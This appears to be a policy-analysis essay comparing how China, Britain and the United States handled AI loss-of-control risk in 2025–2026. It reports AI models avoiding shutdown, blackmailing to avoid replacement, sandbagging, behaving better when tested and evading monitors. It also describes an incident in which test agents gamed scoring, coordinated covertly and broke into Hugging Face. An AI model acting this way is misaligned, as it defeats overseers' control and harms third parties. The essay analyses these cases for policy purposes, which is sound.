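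The framework listed nearly 30 risks without making clear which took priority. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the main aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought the drafters had brought existential risks into policy. But both were interpreting the text, and neither could commit the CAC to enforcing it.

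Sheehan and Singer think the framework was mainly for a domestic audience. Its publishers released it during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings the following week. The framework could also lead to rules. Within four months of the first version's release, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second version came out, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks.

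The first of these standards to take effect were about labeling AI-generated content, partly because labels are easier to specify than tests for self-replication. Starting with labels also fits the CAC's older priorities. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main motive for China's binding AI rules had until then been to control politically sensitive content, and they did not expect this to change.

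### How CAICT ranked the risks

On November 24, 2025, CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety that comes closer than any of these texts to showing how an official body uses risk estimates to set priorities. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI, CAICT considers how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology behind it is.

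CAICT gave high priority to risks that would do great harm, were likely and already appeared in current systems. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because they were likely and involved mature technology but did relatively little damage. Loss of control over a self-aware general AI got medium-low priority, because CAICT judged its severity very high but its near-term likelihood and technical maturity low. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for that risk.

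A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose priority is the product of three scores out of 5. Data leaks get 2 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 5 for maturity, while loss of control gets 5 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 1 for maturity.

| Calculation | Data leaks | Loss of control | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three scores | 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 | 5 × 1 × 1 = 5 | Data leaks |
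| All three, with loss of control more likely | 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 | 5 × 3 × 1 = 15 | Data leaks |
| Severity and likelihood only | 2 × 5 = 10 | 5 × 1 = 5 | Data leaks |
| Severity and likelihood only, with loss of control more likely | 2 × 5 = 10 | 5 × 3 = 15 | Loss of control |
| All three, with severity of loss of control at 200 | 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 | 200 × 1 × 1 = 200 | Loss of control |

Scoring maturity as well as likelihood partly counts the same doubt twice, because if general AI does not exist yet, the technology is immature and danger from it is unlikely in the near term. In the example, tripling the likelihood of loss of control is enough to change the ranking only if maturity is left out. A five-point severity scale also rates a disaster for humanity as at most five times as bad as the mildest problem. If loss of control is given a severity of 200, one hundred times that of a data leak,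 it ranks first even with its other scores still at 1.

CAICT has a reasonable argument for including maturity. Engineers can do more about a system they can examine than about one that nobody has built. This is a reason to spend less on certain countermeasures for now, but it does not make the danger smaller. Officials who read only the final ranking could easily miss that.

#### Which belief does the ranking depend on?

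The ranking depends on a judgment that dangerous general AI is not close. That judgment is related to the claim that AI is weak today, and perhaps to the claim that present methods will not reach general AI. People can hold it without believing that AI understands nothing.

CAICT does hold that belief, however. In its separate January 2026 report, it wrote that language models find patterns and generate probable text without true understanding or thought. It gave this as the reason they invent facts, and reported that every model it tested did so in more than 10% of answers.

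On the following pages, CAICT described evidence that people might struggle to control the same kind of model. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 trials despite instructions to allow it. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 faced replacement in an invented scenario and used blackmail to try to prevent it in up to 84% of trials. CAICT also cited research suggesting that some models behave more safely when they recognize that they are being tested. It evidently did not think that a lack of understanding ruled out such behavior.

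The January report describes AI that surpasses humans and may be self-aware as a distant prospect. The November report also links loss of control to self-awareness, and cites AI agents that talked in a nonhuman language as a sign of self-awareness. This is weak evidence, because two programs can exchange data in any format without being aware of anything. Linking the two also makes it easy to dismiss loss of control using Searle's argument against machine minds, although o3 did not need consciousness to avoid a shutdown.

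Deflationary beliefs may therefore have influenced the ranking through this definition. But CAICT gave low near-term likelihood as its reason, and many people who believe machines can understand would have agreed with that estimate in 2025.

#### What China tests

CAICT acknowledged, with unusual directness for an official body, that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods but focus on different problems. Foreign testers pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers mainly check whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values.

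CAICT also studied risks beyond political content. It examined 15 open coding models and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. In one set of tests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT therefore had measurements to justify making this kind of misuse a high priority, but it had little comparable evidence of its own about loss of control.

Chinese testers looked for sensitive content even in a model's reasoning. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, reports a joint test of DeepSeek R1 by CAICT and Ant Group. About 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new kind of content risk. A British or American tester would more likely check the same reasoning for signs that the model planned to deceive someone.

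CAICT had tested for such signs in its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, which included an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Ding at first thought that CAICT had since narrowed its tests, but withdrew that claim after finding the results for coding models.

Zhou's laboratory in Shanghai is a more important exception. In July 2025 it published tests of recent models for self-replication, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It found that no model had crossed its most serious thresholds, though some reasoning models had crossed the lower ones for self-replication or deception. Chinese researchers could therefore test for loss of control, but no regulator required companies to run such tests.

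### Human control and party control

Chinese public statements about AI risk are hard to interpret, partly because the central term, "loss of control," is vague. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's security studies center (CISS), notes that Chinese writers had no established definition of the term for AI. The ordinary word can mean that a machine fails to follow its rules or that people can no longer manage it, so a speaker who uses it may be worried about an unreliable chatbot or about the end of human civilization.

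Official wording also varies by audience. CnAISDA puts "safety" before "development" in its English name but reverses the order in Chinese. Scientists at state institutions also have reasons to avoid contradicting the party, and there is no way to tell how many warnings went unpublished. In the China Daily article *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argued that countries and companies were competing internationally to define AI risk, promoting the definitions that suited them.

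Experts and leaders can also say different things at the same event. In November 2025 a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes, published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report warning that AI might threaten human survival. Zeng co-led the committee. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions hardly mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. The committee's report lists two CAICT employees among its contributors, yet a CAICT report that month ranked loss of control as a medium-low priority.

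Hannas and colleagues suspect that much of the official concern about safety is really about political control. Large models are difficult to censor because nobody can fully inspect how they work. Hannas and colleagues argue that an AI with built-in values, like the one Zhu proposes, could solve this problem for the leadership by spreading the party's ideology, "potentially forever". They infer this connection to party ideology. In his quoted remarks, Zhu talks about human values and about using AI safely in important parts of the economy.

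Their explanation works well for the 2023 measures and the TC260 standard, whose political requirements are explicit. It works less well for tests of attack code or the proposal to remove knowledge about weapons from training data, because a government could want both even if it allowed complete freedom of speech. The party may also sincerely fear losing control of AI, since a system that escaped human control would also escape the party's.

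A proposal by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, shows how closely safety and political control can be connected. Citing scientists' warnings about superintelligence, he argued in 2025 that a future law should let the State Council suspend the development or use of extremely dangerous AI. The government could use the same power to stop a model that was merely inconvenient to it, and Zhou wanted strict conditions to prevent such abuse. But a comprehensive AI law was not an urgent priority for China's legislature, and legal scholars disagreed about whether the country needed one.

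## 2025 in the United States and the United Kingdom: safety institutes turn toward security

In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both men dropped the word "safety" and emphasized national security, but only the British government kept loss of control among its institute's tasks. Several widely read arguments that AI was less capable or less dangerous than people feared appeared in the same year, and comparing their dates with those of the two announcements can show whether they came early enough to influence officials.

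### What the British institute dropped and kept

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, his examples of serious risks were all forms of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work on these risks with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Most of its work stayed the same, but a comparison with the UK government's founding paper shows that some of it changed, although Kyle had said that it "won't change".

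| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | One of four test areas | Kept |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | Mentioned, mainly as cybercrime | New team |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of the test area on effects on society | Dropped |
| Manipulation of users | Part of the same area | Kept, as "human influence" |
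| Weak safeguards | One of four test areas | Kept |
| Loss of control | One of four test areas | Kept, with new research money |

The press release did not mention loss of control, but ten days later Kyle (2025) raised it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He cited the January 2025 edition of Yoshua Bengio's international report as a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. A minister was thus repeating, in an official text, a scientist's argument for taking loss of control seriously.

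Kyle told Onwurah that other programs in his department would deal with bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was doubtful. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. Disbelief in machine understanding does not easily explain the decision to drop the focus on bias. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues, who denied that language models understand anything, had put bias near the top of their list of dangers, so a government following their view would have been unlikely to drop it.

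#### Testing for loss of control

The institute published a new research agenda in May, according to the trade association techUK (2025). The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk, including autonomous systems. Researchers in that area had built 50 tasks to measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. In one task, the system has to copy a model's weights while doing legitimate work, without alerting another language model that is monitoring it.

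They were also worried about sandbagging, in which a system hides a dangerous ability or tendency during tests. A system could do this by misbehaving very rarely. If it misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, testers who run it 1,000 times have less than a 10% chance of seeing the behavior, but a million runs by customers would produce about 100 cases. A system could also wait until a date after the tests to misbehave, or behave well whenever it detected a test. The institute planned research on all three methods.

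The institute also wanted to find out whether models have a theory of mind, which they would need in some form to deceive people on purpose. This turned part of the dispute over machine understanding into something officials could measure.

#### The Alignment Project

On July 30 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend and remain under human oversight. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project began with more than £15 million. It offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in free cloud computing, and access to private investors. Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, both Turing Award winners, joined its advisory board. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, warned that capable systems with the wrong aims "could act in ways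 beyond our ability to control".

By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, and the AI Security Institute had chosen its first 60 grants. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund is small compared with the institute's budget of £66 million a year, and some of the money comes from companies whose systems the researchers want to control. Still, the British government funded more research on loss of control after it removed "safety" from the institute's name than it had before.

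In October the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that his agency was also thinking about autonomous systems that might evade human control. The House of Lords Library quotes him as saying that AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless. Searle had missed this point in his review of Bostrom's book. The government had also commissioned a RAND study on how to prepare for loss-of-control emergencies, but it had not published the law on powerful AI models that Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto.

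Kyle told Onwurah that the new name matched what the public expected of such an institute. Labour, in office since July 2024, was also counting on AI for economic growth, and Kyle announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on the day of the renaming. The timing makes it plausible that he also wanted to please Washington, though there is no public record of him giving that as a reason. Three days earlier, Vice President J.D. Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the United States and the United Kingdom had both refused to sign the summit's declaration.

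### "Demonstrable risks" in Washington

American policy changed sooner and more sharply. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, and three days later signed a new order that effectively ended the testing requirements in Biden's. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform.

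Lutnick announced CAISI on June 3. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. CAISI was to be the AI industry's main contact in government, make voluntary testing agreements with companies, and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

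| Subject | Under Biden | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | In the executive order and the institute's work | The only named examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Individual rights | Part of the institute's scope | Not named |
| Evading human control | One of three dangerous abilities in the order; not in the institute's launch announcement | Not named |
| Foreign AI systems | Not singled out | Tests for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |
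| Other countries' rules | Cooperation with other safety institutes | Resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" |

ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) described the old institute's scope as risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considered CAISI a continuation of the institute's core mission. That was true of the tests for weapons and hacking. The clearest change on loss of control was the end of the reporting rules in Biden's order. The American institute never had as explicit a mandate on loss of control as the British one.

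Which risks are "demonstrable" depends on what counts as a demonstration. Nobody had shown that AI had helped anyone kill people with a biological weapon. Testers could only show that a model had some of the necessary knowledge. They could show early signs of loss of control in much the same way, and in late May researchers had published experiments in which OpenAI's o3 avoided shutdown and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail. These situations were artificial, but so are most tests of weapons knowledge. Because Lutnick introduced his examples of demonstrable risks with "such as", CAISI could have studied both kinds of evidence.

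He also told CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems from hostile countries. Some of the methods for finding behavior that a foreign developer hid in a model could also find behavior that a model learned on its own, but the mandate mentioned only the foreign threat.

#### The Action Plan

Seven weeks later the White House published a broader strategy, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. Its introduction, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), describes a race for global dominance in AI. Most of the plan is about winning that race through fewer regulations, more data centers and exports of American technology. The section on the most powerful models lists cyberattacks, weapons and new security vulnerabilities as possible dangers and puts CAISI in charge of evaluating them.

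In the plan, the White House also acknowledged, as Lutnick had not in his statement, that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It told DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to start a program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. The next national research plan was also to prioritize these subjects.

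The White House justified the program by arguing that military commanders cannot rely on a system whose behavior they cannot predict. A researcher who fears that AI will escape human control would want much of the same work, but research that makes a weapon obey its commander might not cover a system that is trying to avoid correction. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the British fund came a week after the White House had called for similar funding, though the White House did not specify an amount for its program.

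#### The order on "woke AI"

On the day he released the plan, Trump also signed an order on the output of AI systems. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) called diversity, equity and inclusion one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that developers could build into a model. As an example, it cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in images.

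The *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), as summarized by AGORA, required federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers were not to deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers. The order allowed exceptions for national security systems.

This is content control, though much weaker than China's. It covers only what the government buys, and a company can sell any lawful chatbot to everyone else. But a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to adjust its public model too, because maintaining two versions is expensive. The Action Plan also directed CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Chinese Communist Party talking points, and called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk.

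The order claimed that developers put bias into models and that this bias distorts the output. That could be true whether or not a model understands its output, so the claim did not rest on any theory of machine understanding. Its motive was openly political, and the fight over diversity programs was much older than language models.

### The case for treating AI as normal

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. Change takes that long because a new ability in the laboratory has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organizations have to reorganize around it. American factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and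 production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also cited a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor focused on power, meaning the ability to change the world, rather than on whether machines understand. They argued that people can withhold power from a very intelligent system. Companies can limit its access, monitor it, and build in automatic shutoffs. They doubted the common scenario in which a machine takes an order too literally and destroys everything in its way, because a system with such poor judgment would fail at ordinary errands long before anyone trusted it with a power grid.

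They also doubted that developers could prevent misuse by making models safe. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so spam filters and bank security are better defenses. They argued that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because one failure could then affect everyone. They preferred resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, and recommended measures including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger cyberdefenses. Many of these would be useful even if their view of superintelligence was wrong.

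Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where a system behaves well because it recognizes a test. A company could then give the system more access because of a good record that means little. They accepted that deception was possible but regarded it as an engineering problem that researchers could work on. They also assumed that companies would be cautious with unreliable systems, pointing to self-driving cars, where careless firms lost out. But companies that let AI agents manage their software do not face the strict regulators or very visible accidents that self-driving car firms did.

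### Apple's puzzles

In June, six Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which challenged a narrower claim. They tested "reasoning models", which write out their working at length before answering, on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, ferrying pairs across a river and rearranging blocks.

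Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest puzzles. As reasoning models neared the difficulty at which they failed, they wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11. The Apple team suspected that such river puzzles were rare in its training data, which would mean it relied more on familiar examples than on a general method.

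Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy replied within days, jokingly listing the model Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that some of the river puzzles were impossible because the boat was too small, and that the models had received a zero for not solving them. Some models had also cut their Tower of Hanoi answers short because the full list of moves was too long. Several succeeded with 15 disks when asked for a program that printed the moves. Lawsen later said his paper had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but the point about the impossible puzzles was correct.

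The length limit cannot explain all the failures, since the models mostly failed at ten disks, where the full list of 1,023 moves would have fit. A simpler explanation is that a small chance of error on each move adds up. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and one wrong move spoils the answer. The table gives the chance of a perfect answer if every move has the same probability of being right.

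| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | About 0 | About 0 |

A solver therefore seems to collapse somewhere between five and ten disks even if its accuracy on each move stays at 99%. Accumulated errors do not explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, so the Apple researchers had found a real weakness. But the result is weak evidence about control. A person would also make mistakes in a list of 1,023 moves and would sensibly write a program instead, which a system that can use a computer can also do.

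### GPT-5 disappoints

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* described the general response as underwhelming, because people had waited more than two years for a successor to GPT-4 and this one was not much better than models already on sale. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Financial Times that GPT-5 had been the central icon of the attempt to reach general AI by scaling, and that it had not worked. In *The last few months have been devastating*, he called anyone who thought the current approach was close to general AI "delusional". Marcus makes the third deflationary claim as forcefully as anyone, but in 2023 he also asked the US Senate for a federal agency to oversee AI.

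GPT-5 disappointed partly because OpenAI had released several stronger models since GPT-4 under other names, so the improvement over the latest of them was small. METR, the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person two hours and 17 minutes. For o3, released less than four months earlier, the task length was about an hour and a half. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* cited METR's results as evidence of rapid progress, but predicted that policymakers would hear only about the slowdown.

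### Did any of this reach officials?

Two of Trump's advisers made deflationary claims in public. David Sacks, a technology investor, wrote on X the weekend after GPT-5 came out that the "Doomer narratives were wrong." He called general AI overhyped, said that people had to prompt models heavily and check their output, and put models "still at zero" in setting their own objectives (Lichtenberg, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, 2025). This last point is the fourth deflationary claim, that AI has no goals of its own. But Sacks accepted that AI was improving strongly (Marginal Revolution, *David Sacks is correct*, 2025).

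Sacks's main evidence was that the leading models performed about equally well. He said the pessimists had expected one model to improve itself and leave the rest behind. The similar performance is evidence against a sudden takeover by a single system in 2025, but it does not show that people can control the systems, since several companies can have the same problem at once. Russell's old warning about the goals people give to machines is an objection to Sacks's point about objectives.

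Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further, calling the notion of imminent general AI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong", as quoted in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. One disappointing release was at most evidence that general AI would take somewhat longer.

Sacks and Krishnan spoke after Lutnick and the White House had set the mandates, so their statements could not have caused them. In *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Mowshowitz made the same argument about the administration's decisions on chips and exports, writing that "Causation doesn't run backwards in time." He also thought Sacks had been saying much the same since joining the government, so Sacks may have held the belief before he wrote his post. Krishnan was a key architect of the Action Plan, according to the Milken Institute's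 *Sriram Krishnan*. His low expectations for general AI plausibly kept the plan's sections on it short, but the plan still included research on control.

Neither man is a scientist, and their links to scientists are weak. Sacks took one of his phrases, that AI does the middle of a job but not the beginning or end, from the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan. In the remarks Lichtenberg reported, Sacks mentioned neither the Apple paper nor Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by several researchers in which people lose control of superintelligent machines.

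Official texts resemble *AI as Normal Technology* in two places, but it is doubtful that the essay influenced either. The British institute began work on "societal resilience" in 2025, but an independent adviser's plan had recommended this in January, three months before the essay appeared. The White House wrote that slow adoption, not a lack of good models, was holding AI back. Narayanan and Kapoor had said something similar, as had many economists. But Narayanan and Kapoor found slow adoption reassuring in dangerous settings, while the White House wanted a "try-first" culture.

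Party politics explains the American changes better. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order before any of the year's deflationary arguments appeared, and his officials associated AI safety with censorship and regulation. Business interests favored the same changes. Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Sacks had his own investment firm. They had learned as investors to see rules as a cost, but this does not prove that industry dictated the mandates.

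Competition with China was another reason. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reported that Krishnan told an audience in September that the race was about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. An official who defines the race by market share has little reason to support a test that delays a product. But competition can also motivate people who expect more of AI. Someone who believed that the first country to build general AI would dominate the world might be even more impatient with safety rules.

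The British government had access to the same essays, experiments and headlines and faced the same Chinese competition, yet it still funded research on loss of control. It also had an institute with many staff who worried about the problem, and Bengio as an adviser. The deflationary arguments alone therefore cannot explain the difference between the two countries.

Not every American official followed the White House. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in a Senate bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, as well as in California's SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener,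 drew on a report by a group of experts Newsom had appointed on the day of the veto. Fei-Fei Li, who had argued in 2024 that language models are not sentient, was one of the group's three leaders.

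## 2026 in the United States and the United Kingdom: agent incidents, new evidence of ability and new commitments

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order about people who use AI to break into computers. In September he and six companies signed an accord in which the companies also promised to keep their models from breaking into computers on their own, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. Two months later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that humans had to stay in control of AI. The best-known scientists on each side of the dispute changed their views much less than the two governments changed their policies, so 2026 helps separate the influence of scientists' beliefs from that of events.

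### What AI could do by November

In November 2026, a proof made with AI established the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The claim that AI is weak today is no longer defensible for mathematics. The proof does not affect Searle's argument, because he assumed from the start that his imaginary room gave perfect answers. It is only indirect evidence about loss of control, since a system can prove a theorem without doing anything else in the world.

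METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on November 20 that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software, up from about an hour in March 2025. They estimated that the figure was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. If that continued, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

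A 50% success rate should not reassure regulators, even though no company would hand its payroll to a system that fails half the time. If a system makes ten independent attempts at something harmful, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Real attempts are not independent, because the same obstacle can stop all of them, so the actual chance is lower.

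The models did much worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards success and works best when a program can check the answer.

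This weakness may not make AI easier to control. A program can easily check whether an attempt to get into a computer worked, but not whether the attempt was a good idea. Systems trained on such checks might therefore improve faster at acting than at knowing when to stop, though METR did not test this.

Two weeks earlier, METR had published a more alarming assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's AI had been improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own work on the research probably explained most of the increase. If AI ever did all of this work without people, the result would be recursive self-improvement, the process I. J. Good described in 1965.

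Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

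### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Hundreds of these agents went beyond the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI, work at its offices for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. About 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had been using an unauthorized message board. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language summary, gives a total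 of more than 70,000 messages and files and reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

The incident resembles what Omohundro and Russell predicted. OpenAI gave the agents the goal of getting a good score, and they treated access to another company's computers as a step toward it. The incident is also better evidence than the 2025 experiments in which o3 avoided a shutdown and Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail, because nobody had written a scenario to provoke the behavior and the victim was real.

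The comparison has limits because breaking into computers is a normal part of a cybersecurity test, and the agents might behave better when asked to book a flight. The incident also falls short of loss of control as Bengio and his colleagues define it, because OpenAI could still stop the agents even though they acted outside human direction. But it did combine, on a small scale, the three things Bengio and his colleagues think loss of control requires: the ability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and access to something worth attacking.

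A scientist who believes the agents understood nothing can accept this whole account. The incident is a bigger problem for anyone who argues that AI is safe because it has no goals of its own, since the agents needed only the goal that OpenAI gave them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by late September Anthropic had also disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta had disclosed an incident too. METR wanted outside investigators to find out why such incidents happen. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thought they should ask, among other things, whether the agents actively deceived people, whether they would have done something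 worse in other circumstances, and whether they had learned this behavior from particular training runs. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Until one is done, a developer can block the route its agents took but won't know whether they will look for another.

### Which scientists moved

On October 8, in "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to quit the leading developers. His judgment of the companies had become harsher, but he had already been warning about loss of control since 2023. He has based those warnings on what AI systems can do and how they behave.

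Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued in 2025 that AI was a "normal" technology, partly changed their position. On November 10 they and Rishi Bommasani, another AI policy researcher, published "The missing quadrant in responses to AI". They called AI transformative, expected its abilities to keep improving quickly, and took seriously the prospect that AI would automate AI research. They still thought that people and organizations would set the pace of its effects, and they did not assume that automated research would end in superintelligence. They described a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and METR's results ten days later supported this point. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor called METR's more creative tests a welcome change and said he was not surprised that the models fell short.

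Their main policy recommendation, that societies prepare for failures instead of relying on safe models, held up well over the year. In November they called this resilience the most neglected defense. The July incident, in which OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents from one another failed, is harder to reconcile with their earlier confidence that companies would limit what unreliable systems could reach.

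In April, before the summer's incidents and the autumn's results in mathematics, Yann LeCun told his audience that language models were a dead end. His argument was about ability, as it had been in 2023. Agents have since coordinated an attack for several days, which makes it difficult to maintain that such systems cannot plan on a computer. LeCun can still point to the physical world, where a robot's mistakes are slower and more expensive to correct. He had also acknowledged that systems that act without predicting the consequences might be dangerous, which fits the attack rather well.

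Judea Pearl's position is the hardest to interpret. Pearl won the Turing Award for work on probability and causal reasoning, and in 2018 he told Quanta Magazine that deep learning's achievements amounted to "just curve fitting". That claim plays down how well machines understand cause and effect. On November 18, 2026, he signed a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signers also included Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker, who had long doubted that AI would want power.

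Pearl and Pinker show that some skeptics do take part in arguments about AI safety. But a signature on this statement reveals little about what a person thinks machines can do. The signers complained that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Both people who feared such AI and people who thought the warnings were marketing could agree with that complaint. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

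| Scientist | Position in 2026 | Change since 2025 | Argues mainly from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Safety-minded staff should leave the leading companies | Stronger, in the same direction | Ability and behavior |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | AI is transformative, but organizations set the pace | Partial | Ability, and how quickly people adopt it |
| Yann LeCun | Language models are a dead end | None | Ability |
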